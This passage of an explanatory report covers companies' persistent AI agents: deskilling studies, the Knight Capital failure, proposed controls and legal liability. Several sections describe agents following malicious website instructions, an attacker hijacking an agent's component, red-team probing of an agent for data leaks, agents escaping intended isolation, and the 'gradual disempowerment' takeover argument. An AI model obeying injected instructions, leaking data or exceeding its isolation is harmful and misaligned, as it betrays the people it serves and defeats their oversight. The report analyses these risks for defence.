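Shen and Tamkin tested a chat assistant and expected agents to do more damage, since an agent requires even less of the user. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game. Some used an agent that edited the code directly, and others used a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students then answered questions about their own code and added features to the game without the agent.

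Students who used the agent finished the first version faster and more accurately than those who used the chatbot, but they understood their code much less. When they had to extend that code, they did only slightly better, even though they started from better code. After Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the first version, the agent's users did worse. The students still preferred the agent, even though they reported understanding less.

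When students in the study used the agent, those who knew little about web programming produced first versions as accurate as those of students who knew a lot, but they scored lower on the questions about their code. A manager who judges employees by their finished work could not tell which of them would be able to fix it.

Programming differs from most office work, and none of these experiments followed employees for years in a real job. Learning Aldermoor's access policy is also easier than learning a new way to program. But people learn both largely by working through cases, and a persistent agent leaves employees no cases to work through. The participants who learned well with AI took part in the task and asked questions about it, which employees can't do when an agent starts work by itself at night and closes the ticket.

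Shen and Tamkin cite a similar worry from Macnamara and colleagues, that medical professionals who train with AI may not develop the visual skill to identify certain conditions. A hospital might not discover this until the software was unavailable or wrong.

### What Anthropic's engineers noticed

In Anthropic's 2025 survey and interviews, some engineers worried that their skills were fading as they delegated more work to Claude. One said that debugging a hard problem by hand meant reading documents and code that didn't directly help but gradually showed how the whole system worked. The engineer said people now learned less because Claude took them straight to the problem.

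Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision" in which using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires the coding skills that heavy use may weaken. Others at the company were relaxed about this. One engineer admitted that their skills were weakening but said the skills could come back if necessary. Another had lost only less important abilities, such as making charts. Some compared the change to the way earlier programming languages took over tasks like managing a computer's memory, which most programmers no longer need to understand in detail.

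That comparison holds up less well for the reasons behind a process than for the skills it requires. A programmer who has forgotten how to manage memory can relearn it from a textbook, but no textbook explains why Aldermoor keeps suppliers out of one folder.

Employees often pass on such reasons in conversation, and some of Anthropic's staff reported fewer conversations with colleagues. One took 80% to 90% of their questions to Claude. A senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues asked for help less often, but thought the juniors now got better answers and learned faster. About half of those interviewed saw no change in how their team worked together. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience Between Developing Software* (2026), developers likewise reported discussing problems with colleagues less when they used AI. They also more often lost track of what their code was supposed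 to do, though they found and fixed bugs about as often as before.

These are reports of how people felt, and nobody tested whether the engineers' skills had declined. Anthropic's respondents were not anonymous, and people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to answer. More than half said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work, so most were still practising every day. The survey is therefore weak evidence about employees whose jobs have passed to an agent with standing authority, and who may go months without making any of the decisions those jobs involved.

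### When everyone who understands a process leaves

A company can estimate how exposed it is by counting the people who could explain or take over a process. Suppose each of them has a 15% chance of leaving in a given year and they decide independently. The chance that all n of them leave within the year is 0.15ⁿ:

```
One person      0.15                = 15%
Two people      0.15 × 0.15         = 2.25%
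Five people     0.15⁵ = 0.000076    = 0.0076%
```

If five people understand a process and each has a 15% chance of leaving in a given year, the chance that all five leave within one year is less than 0.01%. Over five years, if nobody new learns the process, each person has a 56% chance of leaving (1 − 0.85⁵), and the chance that all five leave rises to about 5%. A company that has hired fewer junior employees, as Anthropic has, may also have fewer people to replace them.

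The calculation fails completely when one decision removes everybody at once. An agent that takes over a process gives the company a reason to abolish the role of the people who understand it. Let c be the chance that the company cuts the whole role in a given year, here an invented 5%. Then:

```
Chance of losing everyone = c + (1 − c) × 0.15ⁿ
```

| People who understand the process | One year, independent departures | Five years, no new learners | One year, with a 5% chance of cutting the role |
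|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 56% | 19% |
| 2 | 2.25% | 31% | 7.1% |
| 5 | 0.0076% | 5.3% | 5.0% |

For five people, the risk in a single year is now about 660 times as high. Training more people in the same role hardly helps, because it reduces only the second part of the formula, so the risk can never fall below 5%. With two people in different roles, where each role has an independent 5% chance of being cut, the risk would be 3.7%, lower than with five people in one role who would all lose their jobs on the same day.

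A company may also move the employees to other work, as ServiceNow says it did with most of its IT support staff. This is much safer than dismissing them because they can still answer questions, but their knowledge goes out of date. If each of five people also has a 20% chance every year of losing a working knowledge of the process, that raises the chance that none of them understands it after five years from about 5% to 46%. The real chance may be higher, because a single change to the process can make everyone's knowledge outdated at once.

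### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, began flooding the market with unintended orders, and staff could not work out why. The firm lost over $460 million, about $10 million a minute. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault back nine years.

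1. Knight's order router once had a function called Power Peg, which split a customer's order into smaller ones. A counter told it to stop when the customer had all the shares. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to a different part of the program. It did not test whether Power Peg still worked.
3. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that was supposed to replace Power Peg and reused the old function's on-switch. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked.
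4. When trading opened on 1 August, orders meant for the new code switched on Power Peg on the eighth server. Without its counter, it kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received.

In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight's staff had a chance to prevent this. Starting at 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent a group of them 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. To understand the error, a reader would have needed to know what Power Peg was, and the firm had last used it nine years earlier.

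Staff made the problem worse when they tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. Removing the code would have made sense if it had been at fault. Meanwhile, Knight stayed connected to the market because it had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

The SEC blamed missing controls, including a second check of the installation and an automatic limit on the firm's total exposure. It did not find that deskilling or staff departures caused the loss, and its order does not establish whether anyone who had worked on Power Peg was still at the firm. So the Knight case is evidence of what can happen when staff don't understand their automation, but not of why they didn't understand it. Knight paid $12 million to settle without admitting or denying the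 findings, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

A company can stop a fault without understanding it. Knight's staff could have disconnected the router and looked for the cause later. Aldermoor could also switch off its agent at once, and a wrong folder grant does far less harm than a wrong trade. But somebody would have to handle 400 access requests a week by hand. Diagnosis could also take longer than at Knight, because an agent's mistake may depend on an old note and how a model interpreted it, whereas an engineer could find Power Peg's fault by reading the code.

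### Whether anyone understood the process before

Staff can have an incomplete knowledge of how their company works even without AI agents, and any comparison with companies that use agents should take this into account. Knight, which had this problem without agents, required its compliance department to write a description of the firm's risk controls in 2011. The first version left out a trading group that produced a significant share of the firm's orders, and staff did not add another important trading desk until July 2012, almost a year after the rule took effect. Employees also disagreed about whether some written procedures required them to evaluate controls or only to confirm that they existed.

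Agents may improve a company's records. Anthropic's engineers estimated that they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude, and gave documentation as one example. Setting up an agent can also force a company to write down rules that employees had kept in their heads. If Aldermoor's IT manager had asked the service desk to list every exception to the access policy before installing the agent, someone would probably have mentioned the calibration contract.

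Keeping more records does not guarantee that staff will understand a process better. An agent that does not know about a supplier's contract can still record that it refused the supplier's engineer, and the reason it records may not be what caused the refusal. Accurate, searchable records are still a great help to a successor, who cannot consult the memories of employees who have left.

Business knowledge also still seems to improve the work people delegate. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude rated how well each user understood the particular task, so an accountant who had never written Python could count as an expert if she knew exactly which accounting rules a program had to enforce. A session counted as a verified success if Claude judged that the user had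 achieved the goal and there was firm evidence, such as code passing its tests.

| Result | Novices | More knowledgeable users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33%, from intermediate to expert |
| Verified success in sessions that ran into trouble | 4% | 15%, for experts |
| Troubled sessions that failed without any code written | 19% | 5–7%, for all other levels |

These figures compare sessions on similar kinds of work, so the differences do not arise just because experts choose easier tasks. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate users. In sessions that produced code, people outside software occupations reached verified success almost as often as those in them (29% compared with 34%). A company may therefore be able to lose some coding skill safely, and it may get most of the benefit of a rare specialist by keeping several people with a sound knowledge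 of its business.

Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, which makes the ratings less reliable. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly may have made its user look like a novice. Anthropic also left out non-interactive use, which would include most of what a persistent agent does. If a working knowledge of the business roughly doubles the success rate, companies have a reason to keep staff who have it, but the results don't show that they will.

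### The claim that institutions drift

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that as institutions need fewer people, humanity could permanently lose its influence over the economy, culture and governments, even without a sudden AI takeover. In its account, people now keep these systems roughly in line with what they want partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also do so without meaning to, because institutions depend on human work and thought and would fail if they neglected the people who supply it.

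Suppose a director at Aldermoor wants to read the private files of employees who are organising a union. Today he depends on someone in IT to give him access, and that person can refuse, delay or tell a colleague. If an agent controls access and its model does not refuse, he no longer needs anyone's cooperation, and IT staff lose an informal check on him that was never written into policy.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies to let AI make decisions, because those that insist on strict human oversight may lose business to those that don't. They also predict that companies and individuals will invest less in human skills as soon as they expect AI to replace those skills. That would make newcomers less capable and so strengthen the case for using AI. People might notice and resist, but companies that profit from AI could use their wealth to influence politics and public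 opinion. Strikes and boycotts would also become less effective once companies depended less on human workers and customers.

This is an argument about incentives, and the studies of programmers do not test it. Employees can forget how to do a task while their company still depends on them in other ways and remains accountable to customers, owners and courts. Companies may also stay under the control of humans, but far fewer of them, which would be a different problem.

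In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues' scenario treats technology as the force that drives society and people as too passive. He argues that it includes only feedback that makes the problem worse. He expects people to interpret what is happening and organise against it, as they have with earlier technologies, so AI's spread could split into different paths, stall or reverse. He also expects societies to react to what they believe AI is about to do, much as a rumour that a bank is failing can cause a run on it.

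The objection is partly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance and explain why it might fail. The main disagreement is about timing. Resistance is most likely to work while institutions still need the people who resist, and nobody knows whether it would come early enough. Jedlička uses history to suggest possibilities and does not claim that resistance would succeed. He also expects serious social conflict.

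Business failures could also slow this loss of knowledge. Knight had serious capital problems after its loss, and its parent company merged with another firm within a year. Losses like that give competitors a reason to keep people who understand their systems. The warning is weaker for a company whose agents work well for years, because it may never have a failure serious enough to reveal that nobody could take over.

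## Controls proposed for companies and the evidence for them

In 2026, several governments published voluntary advice on how companies should prepare for an agent's failures. With some additions from researchers, the advice can be summarized as seven controls: an inventory of agents, permissions that expire, limits enforced outside the model, authority that grows in stages, a way to stop an agent and undo its work, independent audit, and practice at working without the agent. Few of these controls have published test results.

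The most detailed advice is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The first version dates from 22 January, according to the digital ministry's press release, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). IMDA revised it in May after hearing from more than 60 companies. The framework's main evidence is a set of case studies from companies, several of which sell the products they describe.

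The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance from six security agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, released on 1 May (CISA, 2026). The agencies want companies to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They do not seem to expect full compliance, because they also explain how people should approve an agent's high-impact actions. IMDA does not limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and its case studies include payroll, recruitment and a private bank's checks on where customers' wealth came from.

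The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asks how companies might identify agents and what they should record about each one. It took comments until 2 April and received over 600 formal responses, according to the programme entry for a November conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST also plans versions of its general security controls for single agents and for groups of agents.

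### An inventory with an owner for every agent

An inventory lists every agent in the company, what it may do and who is responsible for it. It should keep agents' forgotten accounts from staying open after a project ends. IMDA recommends that one central system issue all agents' identities and track their permissions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also recommend that systems reject any agent not on the list, and that the company regularly compare the list with the agents that are running.

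Aldermoor would have to compare the names on its list with those on its active agent accounts, because totals can mislead. Suppose it lists 40 agents and finds 46 active agent accounts. If three of the listed agents have stopped, only 37 of the active accounts are on the list, so nine agents are unknown, even though the totals differ by only six. IT should close the three unused logins and find out who set up the nine. The comparison would still miss an agent that uses an employee's login, because it has no account of its own.

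The advice differs on who can own an agent. IMDA accepts a person, a department or a supervising agent. A department is a weak choice because everyone in it can assume a colleague is watching the agent. A supervising agent cannot be held responsible. NIST's project would let a company trace an agent's actions to the person who delegated the permissions, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*.

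The consultancy PwC Singapore splits the work of managing an agent that drafts reports. One person stays accountable for how staff use it, a risk team advises on controls, the developers manage model changes, and specialists check each draft. Aldermoor could do something similar by naming an owner and a deputy for each agent and setting up an automatic warning for when the personnel system records that either is leaving. A list of agents and their owners takes little effort to write but needs regular updates to stay accurate. IMDA and the security agencies give no figures on how many forgotten agents companies have found by using such lists.

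### Permissions that expire

If permissions expire when a task ends, nobody has to remember to revoke them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend giving agents short-lived credentials for each job and checking their authority again at every request. In one of the invented scenarios in their guidance, a company checks a customer-support agent's permissions only when the agent starts. An attacker takes over a scheduling component connected to the agent. Because the agent still relies on its old authorisation, the attacker reaches customers' accounts and then the agents that handle refunds.

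A persistent agent's work may have no natural end, so a company has to set one. According to IMDA, Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that sells data-privacy technology, does this by having its human resources director issue a new signed authorisation before each monthly run of its payroll agent. The authorisation specifies which employees' records the agent may use, the limits for expense claims and the most it may transfer in total, which is the sum of base salaries plus a margin. If base salaries were $5 million and the margin 2%, the agent could overpay by at most $100,000. It could still pay a false expense claim within the limits.

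Aldermoor's IT manager could renew her agent's authority every month in the same way. Each renewal would require her to look at the agent's limits and would leave a dated copy of them, which an investigator needs to judge an old decision. If she forgot to renew, the agent would stop and 300 requests a week would wait. She might also start renewing without reading the limits.

Narrow permissions conflict with what some companies want from a persistent agent. Stability Solutions, which builds blockchain software, runs 26 agents around the clock across almost all of its departments. It gives them access to as much information as possible so that they can, for example, warn engineers that an upgrade clashes with a marketing campaign. IMDA published this as a case study, although elsewhere it advises companies to give agents only the access they need. The case study is mainly about the stricter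 controls on an agent that talks to outsiders. Stability's employees read that agent's messages before they are sent. These controls do not limit the harm an internal agent with wide access could do by mistake.

IMDA concedes that current systems handle some agents badly. The systems usually fix an agent's permissions in advance, but the agent may need different ones as its task changes. They also have trouble with agents that work for several people with different rights, or that start other agents.

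### Limits outside the model

An agent may misread or ignore a limit in its instructions, so IMDA prefers limits that an ordinary program enforces. If an agent should never use a certain tool, the company should block the tool rather than tell the agent not to use it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners apply the same principle to oversight. They want the people who design or run the system to decide when an action needs approval, and they oppose letting agents change their own permissions or write to the logs.

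*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) proposes a test for such limits. Before an action takes effect, the company must be able to prove that the agent has authority, the action meets company policy and the evidence for it is current. Otherwise the system holds, narrows, refuses or escalates the action. For instance, an agent may draft a change to someone's access, but the change must not reach the directory until the checks pass. Sure argues that a log alone is not a control, because even a perfect record of a wrong payment does not prevent it.

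Some evidence supports limits enforced outside the model, including He and Yu's small-scale tests of their approval gateway. IMDA also describes tests by Google and Singaporean agencies of agents that operate a computer through its screen. When websites contained malicious instructions, the agents sometimes followed them and visited arbitrary addresses. A list of permitted sites would have blocked those visits even when the model followed the instructions.

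Outdated information, the cause of Priya's refusal, was also a problem for Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company that built an agent to answer security questionnaires. The agent gave wrong answers when its files included expired documents. The developers added version and expiry information to the documents so that only current ones reached the agent, rather than trying to make it better at noticing dates. This is a sensible fix, but the case study gives no error rates from before and after the change.

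Fixed limits suit questions with a clear answer. In the Google trial, an agent that filled in applications for social assistance often included personal details the form did not need. A program cannot easily decide which details are relevant, and the testers suggested giving the agent more specific instructions. IMDA accepts that a second model may be the best safeguard where nobody can write a precise rule.

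The security agencies go further and recommend that several agents approve moderately important actions. They do not specify that these agents should run on different models. In Anthropic's shop, a manager agent missed the same problems as the shopkeeper agent, which suggests that the models should differ.

### More authority in stages

A company can limit the damage from early mistakes by giving an agent little authority at first and adding more as it proves reliable. Both IMDA and the security agencies recommend this, and the agencies also recommend withdrawing authority after failures.

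In October 2025, GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, began giving coding agents only to its own employees, for use on less critical systems and without connections to outside tools. It used this phase to build central logging and test a safer way to connect tools. The next phase will add developers in other agencies, then contractors. The pharmaceutical company MSD sorts its agents into five levels of independence. Agents at the lower levels get a quick review. Before allowing the highest levels, MSD is building a program to enforce its rules while agents run. IMDA reports no count of incidents prevented in either case.

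Dayos, which sells automation software, gives AI agents authority in stages, by type of request. Before it replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent, it scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The replacement took 45 days, and Dayos says it saves $121,000 a year in licence fees.

| Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
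|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Acts once the person who asked confirms; a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems, changes to the list of accounts | Finds the cause and proposes a repair; an engineer approves |
| 10% | Security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

The table would be hard for another company to apply because it puts access requests in the top row and changes to permissions in the bottom row, but granting access usually means changing a permission. Dayos probably means routine access in the top row and changes to the rules themselves in the bottom row, though the case study does not explain how to distinguish them. The table also treats mistakes in the top row as fully reversible. An administrator can remove a wrong grant in seconds, but the employee may have read the files by then. The employee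 who requested access also confirms the agent's solution, which is a poor check on whether the employee should have that access.

Neither IMDA nor the security agencies give a number of correct decisions after which an agent deserves more authority. Simple probability offers a guide. If an agent makes errors at rate p and reviewers recognise a share d of them, the chance of seeing no errors in n decisions is:

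```
Chance of a clean record = (1 − p × d)ⁿ

p = 0.01, d = 1.0, n = 300     0.99³⁰⁰  = 0.049    about 5%
p = 0.01, d = 0.6, n = 300     0.994³⁰⁰ = 0.164    about 16%
```

Suppose Aldermoor's staff check all 300 decisions the agent makes alone in a week and find no errors. If the reviewers catch every error, this is good evidence that the error rate is below 1%. If they catch only 60% of errors, they would still find none in about one week in six when the agent's error rate is 1%. With those reviewers, Aldermoor would need about 5,000 decisions with no errors found, or 17 weeks of checking, to have equally good evidence that the rate is below 0.1%.

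The count should restart whenever the agent changes substantially. IMDA suggests that a new model may call for a full review. If a vendor replaced its model every three months, Aldermoor would not finish counting before the next replacement. A good record with shared folders is also weak evidence of how the agent would handle payroll.

### Stopping an agent and undoing its work

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want companies to prepare and test procedures for containing an agent and recovering from its mistakes. IMDA recommends a way to take agents offline, and a fallback for serious failures. At Aldermoor, a complete procedure would have six steps:

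1. An employee on duty turns off the agent's triggers, so that no timer or new ticket can start it.
2. IT cancels its credentials, including short-lived tokens, and sends a test request to confirm that the systems refuse them.
3. IT cancels any requests the agent has waiting in other services and stops the agents it has passed work to.
4. IT saves a copy of the agent's memory, instructions and logs before anyone changes them.
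5. Using the directory's own records, an employee checks every change the agent made since the fault began and reverses the wrong ones.
6. The service desk takes over the waiting requests.

The security agencies recommend being able to return an agent to an earlier version that worked. That would fix its future behaviour but not undo its past decisions, so Aldermoor would still need the fifth step. Restoring the directory to its state two weeks earlier would also remove hundreds of correct grants and any changes that employees had made since.

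Checking past decisions takes longer the later someone notices the fault. After ten working days, the agent has decided 600 requests on its own, and checking them at two minutes each takes 20 hours. After a delay as long as the one in the Australian Medicare case, checking would take about 120 hours. Staff cannot undo some results. IMDA's examples are a contract or sale, which creates obligations to someone else, and an email to an outsider.

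Agents are also harder to stop once they work with agents from other companies. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, distinguishes three situations: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations share agreed rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no authority in charge. In each successive situation, a company has fewer controls it can use on its own.

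Aldermoor can carry out all six steps for its IT agent. If the company also had a purchasing agent that ordered parts through a shared marketplace, it could stop that agent but not the supplier's, which might already have reserved the parts. Aldermoor would then depend on the marketplace's rules or the supplier's goodwill to cancel the order. On the open internet, it might not even know whose agent had accepted the order.

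None of IMDA's case studies describes a drill in which a company stopped a working agent and reversed its decisions. Staff at Knight Capital made the losses worse by removing the wrong code, which is a reason to hold such drills. Aldermoor could practise on a test copy of the agent with ten planted mistakes, then record how many the staff found and how long the old credentials kept working. The drill would take the IT team perhaps a day, and finding a forgotten API key this way would be safer than finding it in an emergency.

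### Independent audit

The people who run an agent have an incentive to judge it favorably, so the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend regular outside reviews of systems in which agents have powerful permissions. They also recommend deliberate attacks by friendly testers. Sure proposes that assessors score an agent on 12 subjects, including authority, memory, safe failure and whether someone can reconstruct its decisions. The company would then approve, restrict, repair or reject the agent. Such scores can seem more precise than they are, because two assessors may judge the same memory system differently.

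In one of IMDA's case studies, City Developments, a Singapore property company, tested an agent that answered employees' questions about the business. It worked with Knovel Engineering, an outside consultancy, to check whether the agent would reveal information that an employee had no right to see. Knovel signed in with seven accounts and tried to reach four areas of data. It asked indirect questions over several messages, such as asking about a hotel's revenue from a property employee's account, and compared the answers with those that authorised employees received. It also gave the agent partly correct versions of its hidden instructions to see whether the agent would complete them.

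Aldermoor could use the same method to test for the confused deputy problem. An auditor would sign in as Tom from sales and ask the reporting agent about regional costs, salaries and customer contracts. This test can find a leak but cannot rule out leaks from other questions.

IMDA also wants companies to audit the people who approve agents' actions. It suggests tracking how often approvers reject or change an action and how quickly they respond, since a low rejection rate or very short response times may mean that they approve without reading. The rejection rate is hard to interpret when agents are mostly right. Aldermoor's managers review 80 sensitive requests a week. If 1% of the requests are wrong and careful managers recognise 60% of the errors, they would correctly reject about one request every two weeks. They would have about a 6% chance of making no correct rejections in six weeks,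 so an auditor would need months to distinguish them from managers who approve everything. The auditor could tell sooner by planting a few wrong requests.

The advice gives little detail on what makes an auditor independent. Dayos relies on a "designated reviewer", but its case study does not specify whom that person reports to. At Aldermoor, the IT manager wrote the limits, chose the agent and would have to explain any failure, so the auditor should not report to her.

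### Rehearsals without the agent

The advice gives the least detail on whether staff still understand the work. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend building "AI literacy" and maintaining human understanding as agents gain independence, but they do not explain how to check that understanding. AI literacy alone does not ensure it, because an employee can know a lot about AI without knowing why Aldermoor keeps suppliers' engineers out of a folder.

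IMDA warns that staff may lose the ability to run critical processes by hand. It wants companies to identify the core skills of each job and give staff enough training and real work to maintain those skills. It does not set a test of those skills or recommend a rehearsal, and none of its case studies describes one.

Aldermoor could keep its service desk staff in practice in two ways. They could handle 20 randomly chosen access requests by hand each week, which takes two hours at six minutes each and keeps them familiar with ordinary cases. Or Aldermoor could switch the agent off for one day a month and have staff handle all 80 of that day's requests, which takes eight hours. The monthly day takes about the same time over a year and also tests whether staff can find half-finished requests and pending approvals. Endsley and Kiris's work suggests that people lose this grasp of the current situation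 when they only watch, and handling individual requests alone would not restore it.

A rehearsal shows whether staff can do the work, but not whether they know the reasons for it. Every three months, a manager from another department could pick five of the agent's decisions and ask a service-desk employee which rule applied, why the rule exists and what would happen if Aldermoor dropped it. The manager would check the answers against the policy, the contracts and the directory. If nobody could explain why suppliers have no access to the calibration folder, the company would find out while it might still employ someone who remembered the contract.

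The studies of programmers support the idea behind these exercises, because people who worked through problems themselves learned more. The studies do not show how often office staff need to practise, or whether two hours a week is enough.

### AI developers and their own agents

AI companies use their own agents early and have the expertise to control them, so their experience is a useful test. Tencent, a Chinese technology company, develops AI models and gives its engineers a coding agent called CodeBuddy. IMDA describes CodeBuddy's standard settings, which let the agent read files without asking. Permission to edit files lasts one session, while permission to run a command can be permanent for that command or project. CodeBuddy can ask again if a command the engineer has already allowed reappears with a suspicious addition.

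These settings reduce interruptions, but an engineer who permanently approves a command while busy gives the agent standing authority almost by accident. The case study gives no figure for how many suspicious commands the software catches. CodeBuddy also explains complicated commands in plain language, which helps only if the explanation is correct. In Tencent's sample, the agent itself appears to write the explanation.

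Isolating agents is another common recommendation. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, where agents were less isolated than the companies believed, show why companies should test that isolation. IMDA advises attempting forbidden actions before deployment to confirm that the system blocks them.

Stopping an agent can also make it harder to learn from what it did. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, so METR could not rerun its decisions. A locked copy on an isolated computer, open only to approved investigators, would have preserved the evidence while keeping the model out of use. Aldermoor's vendor controls its model, so Aldermoor would have to arrange access to old versions in the contract.

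### Whether the controls cancel the savings

Companies buy agents to save time, and every control reduces that saving. For now, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners would prioritize resilience and reversibility over efficiency. They also suggest that a company consider whether to eliminate a low-value process before automating it. IMDA seeks a balance between control and efficiency, and considers constant human oversight of every agent impractical at scale.

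The usual reply is that a company can apply strict controls where mistakes are serious or permanent and looser ones elsewhere. An invented estimate for Aldermoor illustrates how much this matters. Before the company used the agent, the service desk spent six minutes on each of 400 weekly requests, and managers or IT security spent ten minutes on each of the 100 that were sensitive or unusual.

| Hours a week | Before the agent | Agent, with ten-minute approval of every request | Agent, with controls that follow risk |
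|---|---|---|---|
| Requests handled by the service desk | 40 | 0 | 2 |
| Approval by managers and IT security | 17 | 67 | 17 |
| Checks after the agent has acted | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Inventory, audits and drills | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 57 | 68 | 30 |

Carefully approving every request would take Aldermoor more time than it spent on requests before it had an agent. Applying stricter controls only to sensitive requests saves the company 27 hours a week. Managers already had to give approvals for payroll and customer data, so these add no new work. At $40 an hour, the company saves about $56,000 a year, so it comes out ahead only if the agent's licence, setup and maintenance cost less than that. Companies that leave out the time spent on controls when they compare an agent with their old process will expect to save more.

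Better containment can also replace some approvals. GovTech found that constant approval requests tired its developers, so it let them run the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where a mistake can do little harm and the agent may run some commands without asking. This works well for code, which a programmer can test before release, but there is no equivalent for emails and payments because they take effect outside the company.

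Matching the strictness of controls to risk depends on someone judging the risk correctly, as the Dayos table shows. For access requests, Aldermoor should consider both whether an administrator could reverse a mistake and what an employee could do or learn before that happened. By that standard, the folder for the unannounced product should be treated as strictly as payroll, even though granting access to it takes the same click as for any other folder.

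### Aldermoor with all seven controls

The table applies the controls to Aldermoor's IT agent. Some serious risks remain even if the company carries out all of them well.

| Control | What Aldermoor does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Names an owner and a deputy, and compares the list with active accounts every month | An agent that uses an employee's login stays hidden |
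| Expiring permissions | Renews the agent's authority each month and most folder access every 90 days | The IT manager renews without reading |
| Limits outside the model | Sends every payroll, finance and customer-data request to a manager, whatever the agent calls it | The agent picks the wrong folder among those it may open |
| Authority in stages | Starts with mailing lists, and adds shared folders after 5,000 clean decisions | A new model behaves differently |
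| Stop and undo | Holds a drill twice a year | An employee has already read or copied a file |
| Independent audit | Has outsiders test access, and plants wrong requests among the managers' approvals | The test misses the question that causes a leak |
| Rehearsal | Handles 20 requests a week by hand, and asks staff to explain five decisions a quarter | Nobody thinks to ask about a rare exception |

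The designer's mistaken access would now expire within 90 days unless she renewed it, and an employee checking the agent's decisions against the directory would have a good chance of finding it within a week. If Aldermoor had put the unannounced product's folder in the sensitive group, the agent could not have granted access on its own. Priya's refusal would also come up in the weekly checks, but the reviewer would recognise it as wrong only if they knew the audit was over.

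The controls help much less with the agent's other job, sorting the IT queue. IMDA's suggested points for human approval include high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour. Wrongly giving a ticket a low priority may not meet any of these criteria, because it is an ordinary action that anyone can reverse until the employee's deadline has passed. Aldermoor could send every ticket that has waited four hours to a person, whatever its label. That would still be too late for the engineer who needed a folder for a two o'clock meeting if she had asked at noon. A much shorter limit would overwhelm staff with correctly ranked tickets, since ordinary tickets wait 77 minutes on average in the earlier queueing example.

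## Legal duties and responsibility for an agent's decisions

The seven controls are voluntary, but a company may have to pay for its agent's mistakes whether or not it adopts them. An agent has no money and cannot appear in court, so anyone it harms has to claim from the company that used it, the vendor that supplied it or an employee. Other laws require companies to keep records or involve a person. Legislators wrote most of these laws for decisions about people, such as hiring and lending, so they cover only some of an agent's decisions.

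### The company that uses the agent

The best-known ruling concerns a chatbot, which is simpler than an agent. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It answered that passengers could apply up to 90 days after buying a ticket, but linked to a page where the airline said it accepted no applications after the trip. Moffatt paid full price for two flights and then applied for the reduction, which Air Canada refused.

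In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for the chatbot because it was part of the airline's website.

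The tribunal asked whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care to keep its information accurate, rather than holding it liable for every error, so a company that tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a defence. Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked and did not produce the contract terms it relied on. It also offered no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure. A company that cannot produce an agent's records may also lose for lack of evidence.

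*Moffatt* binds no other court, but later rulings have reached similar results. A German court held Google responsible for an AI-written search summary that falsely linked two Munich publishers to fraudulent schemes, according to Security Management's *Court Holds Google Liable for Incorrect AI Answers*. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) compared a Canadian ruling with a German one that was under appeal in June, and suggested that courts are in effect holding companies strictly liable for what their chatbots tell customers. Under strict liability, a company is liable even if it was careful, which goes further than the reasoning in *Moffatt*.

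DLA Piper also describes California's AB 316, which stops defendants from arguing that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm". They can still dispute causation or argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm or that someone else shares the blame. Aldermoor could not defend itself by saying that its agent made the decision alone, but it could try to show that a faulty vendor update caused the harm.

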